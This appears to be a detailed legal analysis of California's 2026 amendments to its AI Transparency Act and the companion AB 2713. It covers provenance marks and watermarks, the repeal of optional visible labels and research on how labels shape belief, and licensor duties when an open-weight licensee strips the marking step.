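**AI upscaling** is a harder case. Ordinary software enlarges a picture by calculating new pixels from their neighbors. An AI upscaler adds detail that resembles the sharp detail in the pictures it was trained on, so a distant face or a license plate can look clear but be wrong. A provider would argue that the exception lists "scaling" and "sharpening" without restricting the method. This is a good argument because the exception matters only when a GenAI system makes the edit, so excluding AI methods would leave it covering almost nothing.

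The state could reply that scaling changes the size of existing content, while an upscaler adds new content. It could also point out that Becker deleted "resampling" from the list in June. Resampling means recalculating an image or sound at a different resolution, which describes upscaling fairly well. But "scaling" stayed on the list, and the committee analyses do not explain the deletion. The provider's argument is stronger on the wording, and the state's is stronger on the purpose of the Act. A mark does little harm to an enlarged video, so the cautious choice is to add one whenever the software generates new detail.

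The list seems to have been written with photographs in mind. It does not mention shortening a clip, changing its speed, stabilizing the picture, adding captions or raising the volume. An AI editor that picks the best 20 seconds of an interview has altered the video, and "cropping" usually means trimming the edges of the frame, so a literal reading of the Act requires a mark on this harmless excerpt but not on the recolored traffic light.

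CITED raised part of this problem in its comments on the March draft, which the Senate's April analysis quotes. It said that excluding minor modifications generally served its aim of useful provenance information, but it hoped for "additional specificity" in how the bill described the editing techniques, to avoid ambiguity. The June changes to the list make clear that saving a video in another format is harmless. They leave selective recoloring, upscaling and shortened clips unclear, so CITED's concern still applies to the law as enacted.

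If the user takes the flood clip to another company's AI editor and has a train added, the second company must mark the result as altered by its own system. But no provision of the Act requires it to preserve Harbor's mark. If its software discards that mark, a viewer who finds only the second company's mark may conclude that the flood footage is real and that AI merely added the train. Software that follows C2PA's standard can avoid this by keeping the earlier history and adding an entry to it. The Act's reference to industry standards encourages this but does not clearly require it.

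### A signed record, a watermark or both

Harbor could embed a signed C2PA record, put an invisible watermark in the picture and sound, or do both. The Act names neither technique. The table compares the options against the Act's criteria, assuming Harbor's verification tool can read whatever Harbor uses.

| Criterion | C2PA record only | Watermark only | Watermark that leads to a stored copy of the C2PA record, plus the record in the file |
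|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys the five entries | Yes | Only through a link, in most cases | Yes |
| Hard to remove | No | Better, but depends on the method | Better, but depends on the method |
| Hard to tamper with | Changes are detectable | Depends on the method | Changes to the record are detectable |
| Works with industry standards | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |

A C2PA record alone does not meet the requirement that a disclosure be hard to remove, since many programs discard the record without anyone intending to. The requirement applies to the disclosure, not to the C2PA record specifically, and Harbor could make its disclosure more durable by adding a watermark. Harbor therefore could not convincingly argue that nothing better is feasible because no data attached to a file can be made hard to remove. Google already uses both methods for video, so another large provider would struggle to call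 the combination infeasible. A small company has a stronger case if it can't find a video watermark it can license or run.

A watermark alone may survive when the record is gone, but one that only Harbor's software can read does not obviously comply with or interoperate with a recognized standard. Harbor could reduce this risk by having the watermark lead to a stored record in C2PA's format, though other companies' software would still need a way to read the watermark to find the record.

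Combining the watermark and the record is therefore the safest way to comply with the Act, though the text does not settle whether the combination qualifies. The section refers to "a latent disclosure" that meets all the criteria, so one could object that two marks, each meeting some of them, are not one disclosure. This objection is much weaker when the watermark and the record are linked, because they then work as a single disclosure with two ways of reaching the same information.

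Technical evidence also favors the combination. In Microsoft Research's modeling, every high-confidence result relied on a valid C2PA record, either still in the file or recovered through a watermark. For the flood clip, the embedded record is enough until somebody's software removes it. After that, a high-confidence result depends on the watermark and the stored copy. The researchers modeled attacks instead of tracking real files online, so their figures show which designs can work, but not how often marks survive in daily use.

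Reuters' July test, in which Meta's detection tool missed more than half of the cropped pictures, comes closer to daily use. SB 1000 treats cropping as too minor to trigger the marking duty, yet in this test cropping often hid an existing mark from Meta's own tool. The test covered only still images from one generator, and its results don't show whether the watermark or the detection tool was weak. A video watermark can be repeated across many frames, which may help it survive, but video is also compressed more heavily.

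It is hard to tell from the available counts how many generators mark their output. By mid-May, 54 products had passed C2PA's conformance program, which is few compared with the many developers who now have duties under the Act. But the program is voluntary and there are other ways to mark output, so generators that haven't passed it may still mark theirs.

### What counts as provenance data

When the user posts the flood clip on a large social media site, the format of Harbor's mark matters as much as its durability. Under the two earlier laws, a provider could have met its own duty with a mark that no platform had to read.

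SB 1000 addresses this gap partly by redefining provenance data. The old definition, which CalMatters reproduces with AB 853, depended on where the data was stored, in the content or in its metadata. The new definition covers information about a file's origin and modification history wherever it is stored, but only if its format follows or works with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body.

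A signed record on Harbor's own servers can therefore qualify. Even an accurate private code in the clip's metadata no longer qualifies unless its format works with a standard. Senate staff said in April that the goal was to align the whole Act and ensure that large platforms were "deciphering such information".

The definition of "provenance data" alone would not have closed the gap, because the marking section never uses the term. Harbor is bound by the separate criterion on industry standards, which does not mention a standards body. This matters for Google's SynthID watermark, which began as one company's technology but has a fair claim to wide recognition because several large companies have adopted it. If no standards body has adopted a specification that SynthID works with, a platform can ignore a SynthID signal that might satisfy the provider's duty. A C2PA record in the same file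 would remove the problem.

The new wording also creates a small ambiguity about the verification tool, which must output any "system provenance data" it detects. That term is a subset of provenance data, so it now excludes information in a purely private format. A tool that recognized a private mark would still have to let people assess whether the provider's system made the file, but it would not clearly have to show the date or version. The ambiguity does not affect providers that follow a standard, as the marking section requires.

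The definition of provenance data refers to a file's origin "and the history of modifications". A newly generated clip has no such history, so a platform could argue that a record showing only its origin is not provenance data. A court would almost certainly reject this argument because it would exclude most AI output from a law about AI output.

### The companion law on deleting marks

Newsom signed a second bill on provenance the same day. He summarized one of the new laws as "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" and allowing access to metadata, a description that fits AB 2713, Assemblymember Wicks's bill on large online platforms. AB 2713 passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly, and became Chapter 856 of the year's statutes.

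AB 2713 is much narrower than the summary suggests, because it applies only to large online platforms, from January 1, 2027. Under the final text on CalMatters, they may not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature", to the extent technically feasible. The law does not apply to the person who made the flood clip, a viewer who removes its mark at home or a company that sells software for removing marks.

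AB 853 already contained a similar ban for content that people upload or that a platform distributes. AB 2713 adds content that people download. If a viewer saves the flood clip from the site and sends it to the reporter, the platform may not knowingly remove Harbor's record from the saved copy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the bill because, it argued, disclosures fail when content leaves a controlled environment and circulates. The ban doesn't help if the viewer records the screen instead, because the platform hasn't removed anything.

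The bill began with a concern about AB 853, which let a platform meet its duty to show provenance data by allowing people to download the content with the data attached. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), copyright owners privately worried that this would encourage piracy. A platform that chooses the download option now offers only the data, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. That format also makes forgery harder, since someone could otherwise use one video's genuine record to make another look credible. The Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America supported the bill.

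AB 2713 makes three other changes that affect the clip:

- The platform has to look for provenance data "otherwise associated with" content, which could include Harbor's stored record.
- It does not have to keep, display or offer for download any personal information.
- Its interface has to show whether the data identifies the clip as AI-generated, AI-altered or recorded by a device.

The wording of the last duty protects platforms. An April draft required an interface that "reliably indicates whether content was generated or substantially altered" by AI, which could have made the platform responsible for whether that indication was correct. Under the August amendments, the platform only has to report reliably what the data indicates. If the flood clip arrives with a forged camera record, a platform that accurately displays the record has complied with this provision.

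Video exposes a weakness in the ban on stripping. Once a platform has recompressed the clip, the hash in Harbor's signed record will no longer match the file. The platform could leave the record attached and so strip nothing, but checking software would then report a mismatch, as if somebody had tampered with the clip. It would be better for the platform to sign a new record that includes the old one and lists the recompression as an edit, but AB 2713 does not expressly require this.

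The law does not protect every watermark, despite the governor's summary, and the word "watermark" never appears in the operative text. There is a good argument that the law protects a watermark that leads to a C2PA record, as part of the system provenance data. But platforms have no duties toward data that does not comply or interoperate with a standards body's specifications, so a site whose compression destroys a purely private watermark breaks no rule, even if its engineers know it does so.

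## The end of the duty to offer a visible or audible label

Harbor's hidden mark helps only people who check for it. Someone scrolling past the flood clip on a phone sees only water pouring down the steps. For 59 days in 2026, the Act partly addressed this by requiring large providers to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure. For this clip, that could have been a caption reading "AI-generated" or a spoken notice at the start of the soundtrack. But users could decline the option. Someone making the clip to fool people would have done so, and Harbor would still have complied with the Act.

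SB 1000 deleted the duty to offer a visible or audible label. The final text on CalMatters does not forbid visible labels, so Harbor can keep offering one or put one on every clip. The repeal also does not change other California laws. AB 2355, a 2024 election law, requires clear disclosures in campaign materials altered with AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

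### The case for deletion and CITED's reply

In April, staff of the Senate's privacy committee reported concerns that visible labels "would be easy to spoof" and could confuse users. Anyone can type "AI-generated" across a genuine photograph in a few seconds, while forging a signed record takes some technical skill. Hidden marks can mislead too. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a validly signed record can claim that a human made an AI image.

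This argument is weak because the repeal doesn't make anything harder to fake. People could write false captions before the Act and still can. The duty would have made things worse only if it had led viewers to trust captions more, and nobody could have observed that when Becker proposed deleting the duty in February, because it had not yet started.

The Legislature found that conflicts between manifest and latent information damage trust. Harbor's software would have written the caption and the hidden mark together, so most conflicts would have come later, from other people's edits. But the old wording could itself create a conflict, because the optional label had to identify content as AI-generated even if a system had only altered it. If someone used Harbor's system to remove a protester from a real video of a council meeting, the caption would have read "AI-generated", while the hidden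 record under the new rules would have read "altered". A viewer could reasonably conclude from the caption that the meeting never took place. The Legislature could have kept the option and fixed this by allowing a second caption, "AI-altered".

ForensicVB wrote that in investigations of child sexual abuse imagery, an AI label, accurate or not, can create uncertainty at the start and draw officers away from urgent cases. It added that "it has been reported" that offenders on the dark web label real abuse imagery as AI-generated, expecting investigators to concentrate on other files. The passage in the Senate analysis names no source for this. If this is happening, the harm is severe, but the repeal does not prevent it, because the offenders type the labels themselves and don't need a provider's labeling feature. ForensicVB's point is a good reason to train investigators to disregard captions,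 but a weaker reason to prefer hidden marks, because an offender could also add a hidden mark to a real image by running it through a generator.

CITED objected to the deletion. It called manifest disclosures "the most accessible way" for a consumer to learn quickly where content came from, and argued that their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading the public "in the vast majority of use cases". It gave no figures, but the point about access is hard to dispute, because viewers can read a caption without using a tool, uploading the file or already being suspicious. A caption also stays visible in a screenshot, which removes a C2PA record, although anyone can crop the caption out.

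### What labels do to belief

Researchers have tested another of Becker's arguments. He wrote that visible labels create a "binary signal" that leads viewers to take labeled content as suspect and unlabeled content as authentic, whether or not either conclusion is justified.

The evidence for the first half is fairly strong. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27. Labels that only identified an image as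 AI-generated did little to change whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so doubt was always the right response. In April 2025, for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each, divided equally among the four combinations of true or false claims and AI or human-made images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. But labels made them less willing to believe true claims with AI images. People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the image. Overall, those who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

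*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar drawback in two larger experiments with a total of 11,044 participants. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe political news posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) had already found the same pattern for text in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain.

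Experiments on labels have had mixed results. *It Works When It Works* describes two in which labels on political images changed people's view of who or what had made the image, but not whether they believed it or intended to engage with it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were given a message about a public policy. Those who knew that AI had written it found it about as persuasive as the others did. In an experiment on science posts with more than 400 people, described in The Debrief, an AI label made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. That study was fairly small and covered only one kind of post, and the image experiments mostly found the opposite effect for false claims.

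The second half of Becker's argument, that labels make everything else look authentic, goes back to research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 3.2 points and raised belief in the rest by about 1.1, when converted to a 100-point scale.

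In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for the same effect with AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with real news photographs and half with AI images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. On a 100-point scale, an "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 9 points (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations).

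That rise is harmful only if it applies to fakes. When the researchers separated the two kinds of unlabeled image, real photographs gained 2.4 points and AI images gained 1.1, an increase indistinguishable from zero. They warn that the study was too small to settle whether the two gains differ. Taken at face value, the figures mean that labels improved people's judgments overall, because they made people doubt labeled fakes and slightly increased their trust in real photographs. Labels could help less in real feeds, where small errors about many unlabeled fakes would add up.

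Other experiments differ on the size of the spillover. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a net effect close to zero, because labels made later unlabeled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more skeptical in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a different side effect, which was that people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made photographs. This effect would make a false date given to an old photograph of a real flood more believable, and an AI label could not correctly be applied to that photograph.

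Becker was therefore right that people read too much into labels. There is stronger evidence that labels lead people to doubt true claims accompanied by AI images than that they lead people to trust unlabeled fakes, which was the more alarming part of his argument.

### When the creator decides

These experiments resemble platform labels more than the option that SB 1000 removed, because the researchers chose which images to label and labeled misleading ones. Under the old law, the creator chose, and a person spreading a fake had good reason not to label it. The labels would therefore rarely have produced the main benefit found in the experiments, which was greater doubt about deceptive images. The main drawback would have fallen on honest creators, such as a charity that labeled an AI image illustrating a true report.

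The spillover is harder to predict. Deceptive images would have stayed in the unlabeled group, which makes misplaced trust in that group more dangerous. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants who saw labels that the platform had a system for labeling AI images, and a missing label means more under such a system than when viewers know labels are voluntary.

Honest creators also had reasons to decline the label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another study it cites, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed that AI had made them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) mathematically models the choice creators face on a platform that requires disclosure. In the model, creators who disclose always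 lose something because viewers discount labeled work, while those who conceal their use of AI lose more trust and face a penalty, but only if the platform catches them. The old Act set no penalty for declining the label. Its hidden mark and free detection tool could reveal that an unlabeled picture came from AI, but only if the mark survived and somebody checked. By the model's logic, creators had little reason to accept the label.

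Records from social media suggest that some people would have accepted the label anyway. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that use AI agents to produce posts. Creators had applied TikTok's AI label to 30 percent of the posts and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12 percent. TikTok had labeled 1 percent. But TikTok requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers, so they would probably use a purely optional label less often.

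Creators who want to label their work can often still do so when they post it. Eight platforms in the sample examined in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, offered labeling tools. However, these labels are part of the platform's display, so if a viewer saves the flood clip and sends it to a friend, the friend receives it without the label, whereas a caption in the picture would still be there.

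### What viewers will see from 2027

From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect standard-compliant provenance data and show users what it indicates. In effect, California has moved the visible label from the file to the platform's interface. This answers the objection about conflicts fairly well, because the platform bases its notice on the hidden data. The notice also reaches people the old option could not protect, because someone who posts a fake without removing that data cannot decline the notice.

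Becker's objection about the binary signal still applies, because a platform that displays "AI-generated" beside some pictures and nothing beside others sends the same signal as a caption. Labeling genuine recordings as well may solve this. Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they added "Verified" labels to some headlines. Platforms will also have to show camera records, but camera makers do not have to add them until 2028, so most genuine pictures will probably have no label in 2027.

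What viewers notice will depend on design. YouTube puts most AI labels in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open, and reserves a more prominent label on the video itself for sensitive topics such as elections, health and news, according to a company statement quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its website. Even when a label appears beside a picture, people may not remember it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image, some with a credit or label. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly.

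The platforms' labels are also not yet reliable. In 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files contained standard provenance signals, yet the platforms labeled only 61 percent of them and commonly stripped the signals after upload. The researchers also had experts review 500 public posts on sensitive subjects. Platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the experts identified, which had a median of 160,000 views. California's display duty did not yet apply, so these figures are a baseline rather than a count of violations.

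If the 61 percent rate continued, 39 of every 100 marked files would reach viewers without a platform label. If 30 percent of creators had chosen a caption under the old law, as on those TikTok accounts, captions would have covered about 12 of those 39 files, probably the ones least likely to deceive anyone.

The table compares what people would find if they came across Harbor's clip in different places in 2027, assuming nobody has cut out the caption or spoken notice.

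| Where someone comes across the clip | If the creator added no label | If the creator chose a caption and a spoken notice |
|---|---|---|
| On a large platform that reads the hidden record | The platform's notice | The platform's notice and the caption |
| On a large platform that misses or strips the record | Nothing | The caption |
| On a site too small for the display duty | Nothing, unless the site chooses to show the record | The caption |
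| In a text message from a stranger | Nothing, unless the recipient uses a verification tool | The caption |
| On the radio, as sound only | Nothing | The spoken notice |

When a platform fails to show the record, a viewer has to suspect the clip and check it with a verification tool, which may find nothing if the platform has also stripped the record. A person who hears the station announcement on the radio has neither a file to check nor a screen on which a notice could appear.

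## A modified open-weight model: what licensors and licensees must do

Every row of that comparison depends on the generator having marked the clip. Someone who downloads a generator and runs it on their own computer can prevent it from marking clips.

Suppose a company called Alder releases the weights of an image model under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. The download includes a program that runs the model and, as its last step, adds a watermark and a provenance record to each picture. A startup called Finch downloads the package, deletes that step and offers the altered generator on a public website.

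This takes little skill. The engineer's August blog post, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, estimates that a user could do it in an afternoon. Alder also can't protect the record with its own digital signature, because if it included its secret key in the download, anyone could sign false records in Alder's name. Whoever runs the model has to sign the records or leave them unsigned.

The Act requires the mark in a picture to be hard to remove, but it does not expressly require the same of the software that adds the mark. Alder can therefore argue that it complies if its package, as released, adds a mark that is as durable as technically feasible. Section 22757.3(b), which deals with licensees who change a licensed system, supports this reading because it suggests that lawmakers expected providers to keep licensing systems that people can change. This reading is less drastic than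 the blog post's, which concludes that the Act either excuses open-weight models from making marks hard to remove or makes those models illegal to publish in California.

### From the download to the Attorney General

The table applies the final text on CalMatters to Alder and Finch. It assumes that Alder discovers the change at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, and that Finch receives any notice as soon as Alder sends it.

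| When | What has to happen | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| When Finch gets its license | Alder tells Finch what the Act requires of licensees | At the time of licensing |
| By Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m. | Alder terminates Finch's authorization or sends a notice of noncompliance | 72 hours from discovery |
| By Monday, January 18, 9 a.m. | Finch brings the model into compliance or stops using it and making it available, and reports to Alder which it did | 96 hours from receipt of the notice |
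| Later, if Finch sends no report or reports that it did neither | Alder reports Finch to the Attorney General | None |

Finch never signed anything or gave its name, so Alder can't write to it at the time of the download. The Act does not prescribe a form for telling licensees about their obligations. A paragraph on the download page would probably be enough, though it is safer to put the same paragraph in a file next to the license, because people pass copies on. The duty applies whenever Alder provides a license, so a model from 2024 needs the paragraph if Alder still offers it. Alder does not have to trace everyone who downloaded it earlier.

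The notice of noncompliance must tell Finch that it isn't complying and that Alder must report it to the Attorney General unless it complies. Alder could send the notice by email. Together the two periods last at most 168 hours, or seven days, plus any time the notice takes to arrive. The Act makes no exception for weekends or holidays. Finch's four days include a weekend and end on the morning of Martin Luther King Jr. Day.

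Finch must both act and report within 96 hours. Grammatically, the limit applies only to the report, but the report has to state which action Finch "took", so Finch must have acted by then. Morrison Foerster also reads the limit as covering both. If Finch kept the original program, it can restore the marking step in minutes. If it retrained the model to remove a watermark built into the weights, four days may be too short, and it would have to take the website down in the meantime.

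The Act sets no deadline for Alder's last duty, reporting Finch to the Attorney General. Alder could therefore wait months, although a court might require it to act within a reasonable time. The Act also doesn't address late replies. If Finch fixes the model but reports this after 100 hours, Alder has arguably not received the report that the Act requires, so a cautious company would tell the Attorney General.

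A false reply is a bigger problem. If Finch falsely writes that it has restored the marks, Alder has received a report of compliance, so it has nothing to pass on, and it does not have to check whether the report is true. If Alder later learns that the report was false, it again knows of a noncompliant licensee, and the most sensible reading is that a new 72-hour period begins.

### Earlier rules and deadlines

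SB 942 required the provider to control its licensees by contract. A 2024 draft, summarized by LegiPlex, gave the provider 72 hours to revoke the license of a licensee who had disabled the marks. The enacted law, reproduced by the law firm Orrick, allowed 96 hours. SB 1000 changed the period twice more before the bill became law.

| Version | What the provider had to do when licensing | What it had to do after discovering a violation | Time limit |
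|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 as enacted | Require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add marks | Revoke the license | 96 hours |
| SB 1000, February and March drafts | Require by contract that the licensee ensure the system includes provenance data | Revoke the license | 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June draft | Include license terms that require compliance and allow revocation, suspension or termination | Terminate the authorization | 72 hours |
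| SB 1000, final text | Notify the licensee of its obligations | Terminate the authorization or send a notice | 72 hours |

The final text also covers more kinds of change. Under SB 942, the provider had to act only if the altered system was "no longer capable" of adding the disclosure. A licensee could have left the marking code in place, turned it off by default and argued that the system was still capable. Under SB 1000, the provider must act if the altered system "no longer complies with this chapter". That wording also covers a system that adds marks but leaves out required information, such as the date.

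### Why revocation fits poorly with open licenses

Revocation works well for a company that runs its model on its own servers. If Finch were a customer with an account, Alder could close the account and the website would stop generating pictures. With open weights, the files are on Finch's machines and Alder can't switch the model off. Other people may also have downloaded Finch's version and put it on other websites.

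Terminating licenses also raised a legal difficulty. In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licenses are "designed to be perpetual and irrevocable". Developers build on other people's work because they expect the permission to last. If Alder had to terminate Finch's license, a studio that had built a product on Finch's version might not know whether its own permission survived. The coalition proposed following a European Union code of practice under which, according to GitHub, documenting best practices for downstream users is enough.

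The blog post notes that the Apache License's grant is irrevocable and that a provider can't cancel it over a violation of a California statute. If Alder had met SB 942's user threshold, the law would have required it to revoke that grant anyway.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free and open-source software, called the coalition's argument sophistry. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, made three main points:

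- none of the widely used generative AI systems is open source anyway, and GitHub named no system that the law would obstruct;
- permissive licenses such as MIT and BSD are irrevocable, but they let distributors add terms, so a company could add one that satisfies California;
- the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute altered versions to share them on the same terms, already has rules for termination and for conflicts with other legal duties.

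The first point fits commercial chatbots better than downloadable image models. Alder's weights are available under the Apache License, which is the license it would have had to revoke, whether or not its whole system counts as open source. The second point is correct for future releases. But a license with an extra term against removing marks is no longer the standard license developers know, and Alder can't add the term to copies people already have.

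The GPL helps less than Kühn suggests. Under section 12 of version 3, someone who cannot convey a program (pass copies to others) while meeting both the license and another legal obligation "may not convey it at all". Finch runs the model on its own server, so it can obey this clause and still generate unmarked pictures. A licensee's rights under the GPL also end automatically if it violates the terms, but removing a watermark does not in itself violate them.

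The August amendments resolved most of the legal conflict. Alder no longer has to put any particular term in its license, and it can send Finch a notice instead of terminating Finch's authorization. The Act itself then requires Finch to fix the model or stop using it. This is compatible with an irrevocable license, because Alder promised only not to withdraw its own permission, not that state law would allow every use. An Assembly analysis on CalMatters describes the change as a "notice-and-cure" provision that takes account of common licensing practices.

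In a letter on August 17, four days before the amendments, the human rights and media group WITNESS (2026) asked Senator Becker to keep mandatory termination. It called termination "the only tool available" against a licensee who removes the marks, and warned that people would learn not to rely on marks if only some AI content carried them. The warning is reasonable, but termination was not the only tool against a company like Finch, because once SB 1000 removed the user threshold, anyone who offered an altered generator to the public could have duties of their own.

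The amendments also oddly narrowed the duty to stop using a system after termination. The June draft required a licensee whose authorization had ended to stop using the system and any copies. The final text requires this only of a licensee who "receives a notice". If Alder terminates Finch's authorization without sending a notice, the licensing rules do not require Finch to stop or Alder to tell the Attorney General. Alder would have to enforce the license itself, presumably in court. A company whose license allows termination would do better to terminate and send the notice as well.

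### What the provider has to know

Alder has to act only if it "knows" that an "identifiable" licensee changed the system and made it noncompliant. SB 942 already required knowledge. In June, Becker added "identifiable" and a statement that providers need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do. The Act does not define "knows" or "identifiable".

If a reporter sends Alder a link to Finch's website, an unmarked picture from the site and a post in which Finch's founder explains how the company removed the watermark, Alder could hardly deny knowing about the removal. If the reporter sends only the picture, Alder can say that the mark may have disappeared later, for instance in a screenshot, and that it has no duty to find out. It is also unclear when a company as a whole discovers something. If an Alder engineer sees Finch's post on a Friday night, the 72 hours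 may have run out before the legal department hears about it on Tuesday.

A username is harder to classify. Suppose an account called "inkfox" uploads an altered copy of the model to a public site. Alder doesn't know who owns the account but may be able to message it. The rule's purpose favors treating inkfox as identifiable, since a provider who can reach a licensee can deliver the notice. Alder could reply that it has identified an account, not a person. People who use the weights under the Apache License are licensees in the ordinary meaning of the word, even if Alder can't name most of them. The blog post therefore goes too far when it suggests that someone who publishes weights under a permissive license has no licensees "in the relevant sense".

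These limits reward companies for not looking for altered copies of their models. If Alder searches public sites every week and finds 40 altered copies from people it can identify, it has to send 40 notices on time, track the replies and report everyone who does not comply, while a rival that never searches has none of this work. Alder also risks a penalty each time it misses a deadline.

The August amendments reduced the problem by making it easier for a company to act on what it finds. Under the June draft, Alder would have had to end a licensee's authorization, which could mean losing a paying customer. Now it can send an email instead. Outsiders can also end a provider's ignorance by sending it clear evidence. The Act creates a channel for this, probably unintentionally, by requiring providers to collect feedback on their verification tools. Someone who complains that Alder's tool fails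 to recognize pictures from Finch's website may give Alder the information that starts the deadline running.

A general duty to monitor would have been worse for open models. Alder could meet it only by making people register before downloading or by building software that reported on its users, and neither would work once copies had spread. The Act could, more modestly, have required providers to publish an address for complaints and answer credible ones, but it does not.

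### Whether licensees should answer directly

In June, TechNet objected that the bill put "the burden of policing downstream compliance" on model developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet wanted licensees to be directly responsible for following the law. "Policing" was an exaggeration, since that draft stated that providers did not have to monitor anyone, though it did require them to punish licensees for known violations.

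TechNet got part of what it wanted. A licensee who receives a notice now has its own duty under the Act, and the provider can leave enforcement to the state. But the duty to fix or stop begins only with the provider's notice, so if Alder never learns what Finch did, Finch has no duty under the licensing rules.

Finch may still be responsible as a covered provider, because the Legislature removed the user threshold partly to reach people who modify open models. Whether someone who alters Alder's model "produces" a publicly accessible system depends mainly on how much they change it and who can use the result.

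| What someone does with Alder's model | Covered provider? | Must obey a notice from Alder? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it unchanged on a public website | Probably not | Not applicable |
| Removes the marking step and runs it on a public website | Probably | Yes |
| Retrains it without marks and posts the new weights | Probably | Yes |
| Removes the marking step, uses it at home and posts only the pictures | No | Probably |

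The licensing rules matter even with such a broad definition of covered provider, as the home user's case shows. A licensee who receives a notice must restore compliance or "cease using or making available" the system, and "using" includes private use. The home user could object that the Act never required a private system to add marks, so removing them did not make it noncompliant. This is a fair argument, but it would give the word "using" little effect.

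Finch is worse off as a covered provider than as a licensee. A covered provider must mark its pictures from the first day, and the Act gives it no 96-hour period to correct a mistake. No provision releases Finch from liability for the earlier days if it responds to Alder's notice on time.

Restoring Alder's original marking step may not be enough either. If Finch has become the provider of a new system, the disclosure should give Finch's name and the altered system's version, but Alder's program would probably insert Alder's name and the original system's version. Finch would also need a verification tool that works with its marks.

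### The altered copy on a hosting site

Finch might also upload its altered weights to a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Starting January 1, 2027, the ban on knowingly hosting such systems applies to the platform whether or not Alder has sent Finch a notice.

The platform could learn about the altered copy most simply from Alder, but the Act requires Alder to tell only Finch and, if necessary, the Attorney General. If Alder sends the platform clear evidence, the platform can no longer plausibly deny knowing. It has no 72-hour or 96-hour period in which to act, so the safe response is to take the copy down at once and put it back if Finch restores the marks. This ban does not require the platform to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

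Even a page that offered only Alder's original weights would be offering something that doesn't mark its output by itself, because the program in Alder's package adds the marks. A literal reading could therefore require platforms to remove many weights that nobody has tampered with. It would make more sense to ask whether the weights come with a working marking step or clear instructions for using one. The blog post advises platforms to find out before 2027 whether they can tell if a given set of weights produces C2PA-compliant data. For weights without a program, that may depend entirely on the software that somebody later uses to run them.

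### Where the reports go

SB 1000 requires the Attorney General to "establish a mechanism to receive reports" from covered providers. It sets no deadline for this and does not specify what a report must contain or whether the public may see it. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General did not appear to have announced such a mechanism.

*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, links to a reporting portal for a different law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models. That portal is not a substitute under SB 1000, which requires reports about licensees to go to the Attorney General.

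The Legislature does not seem to have estimated what the new mechanism would cost. The Assembly's analysis of the August text mentions "potential minor costs" for enforcement, but that estimate comes from a July analysis of the June draft, which did not require the reports. Until the mechanism exists, a provider in Alder's position can write to the Attorney General's office and keep proof of the letter. The duty to report took effect on September 30, and the text does not delay it until a form or website is available.

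## A synthetic voice for a person who cannot speak: the assistive technology exemption

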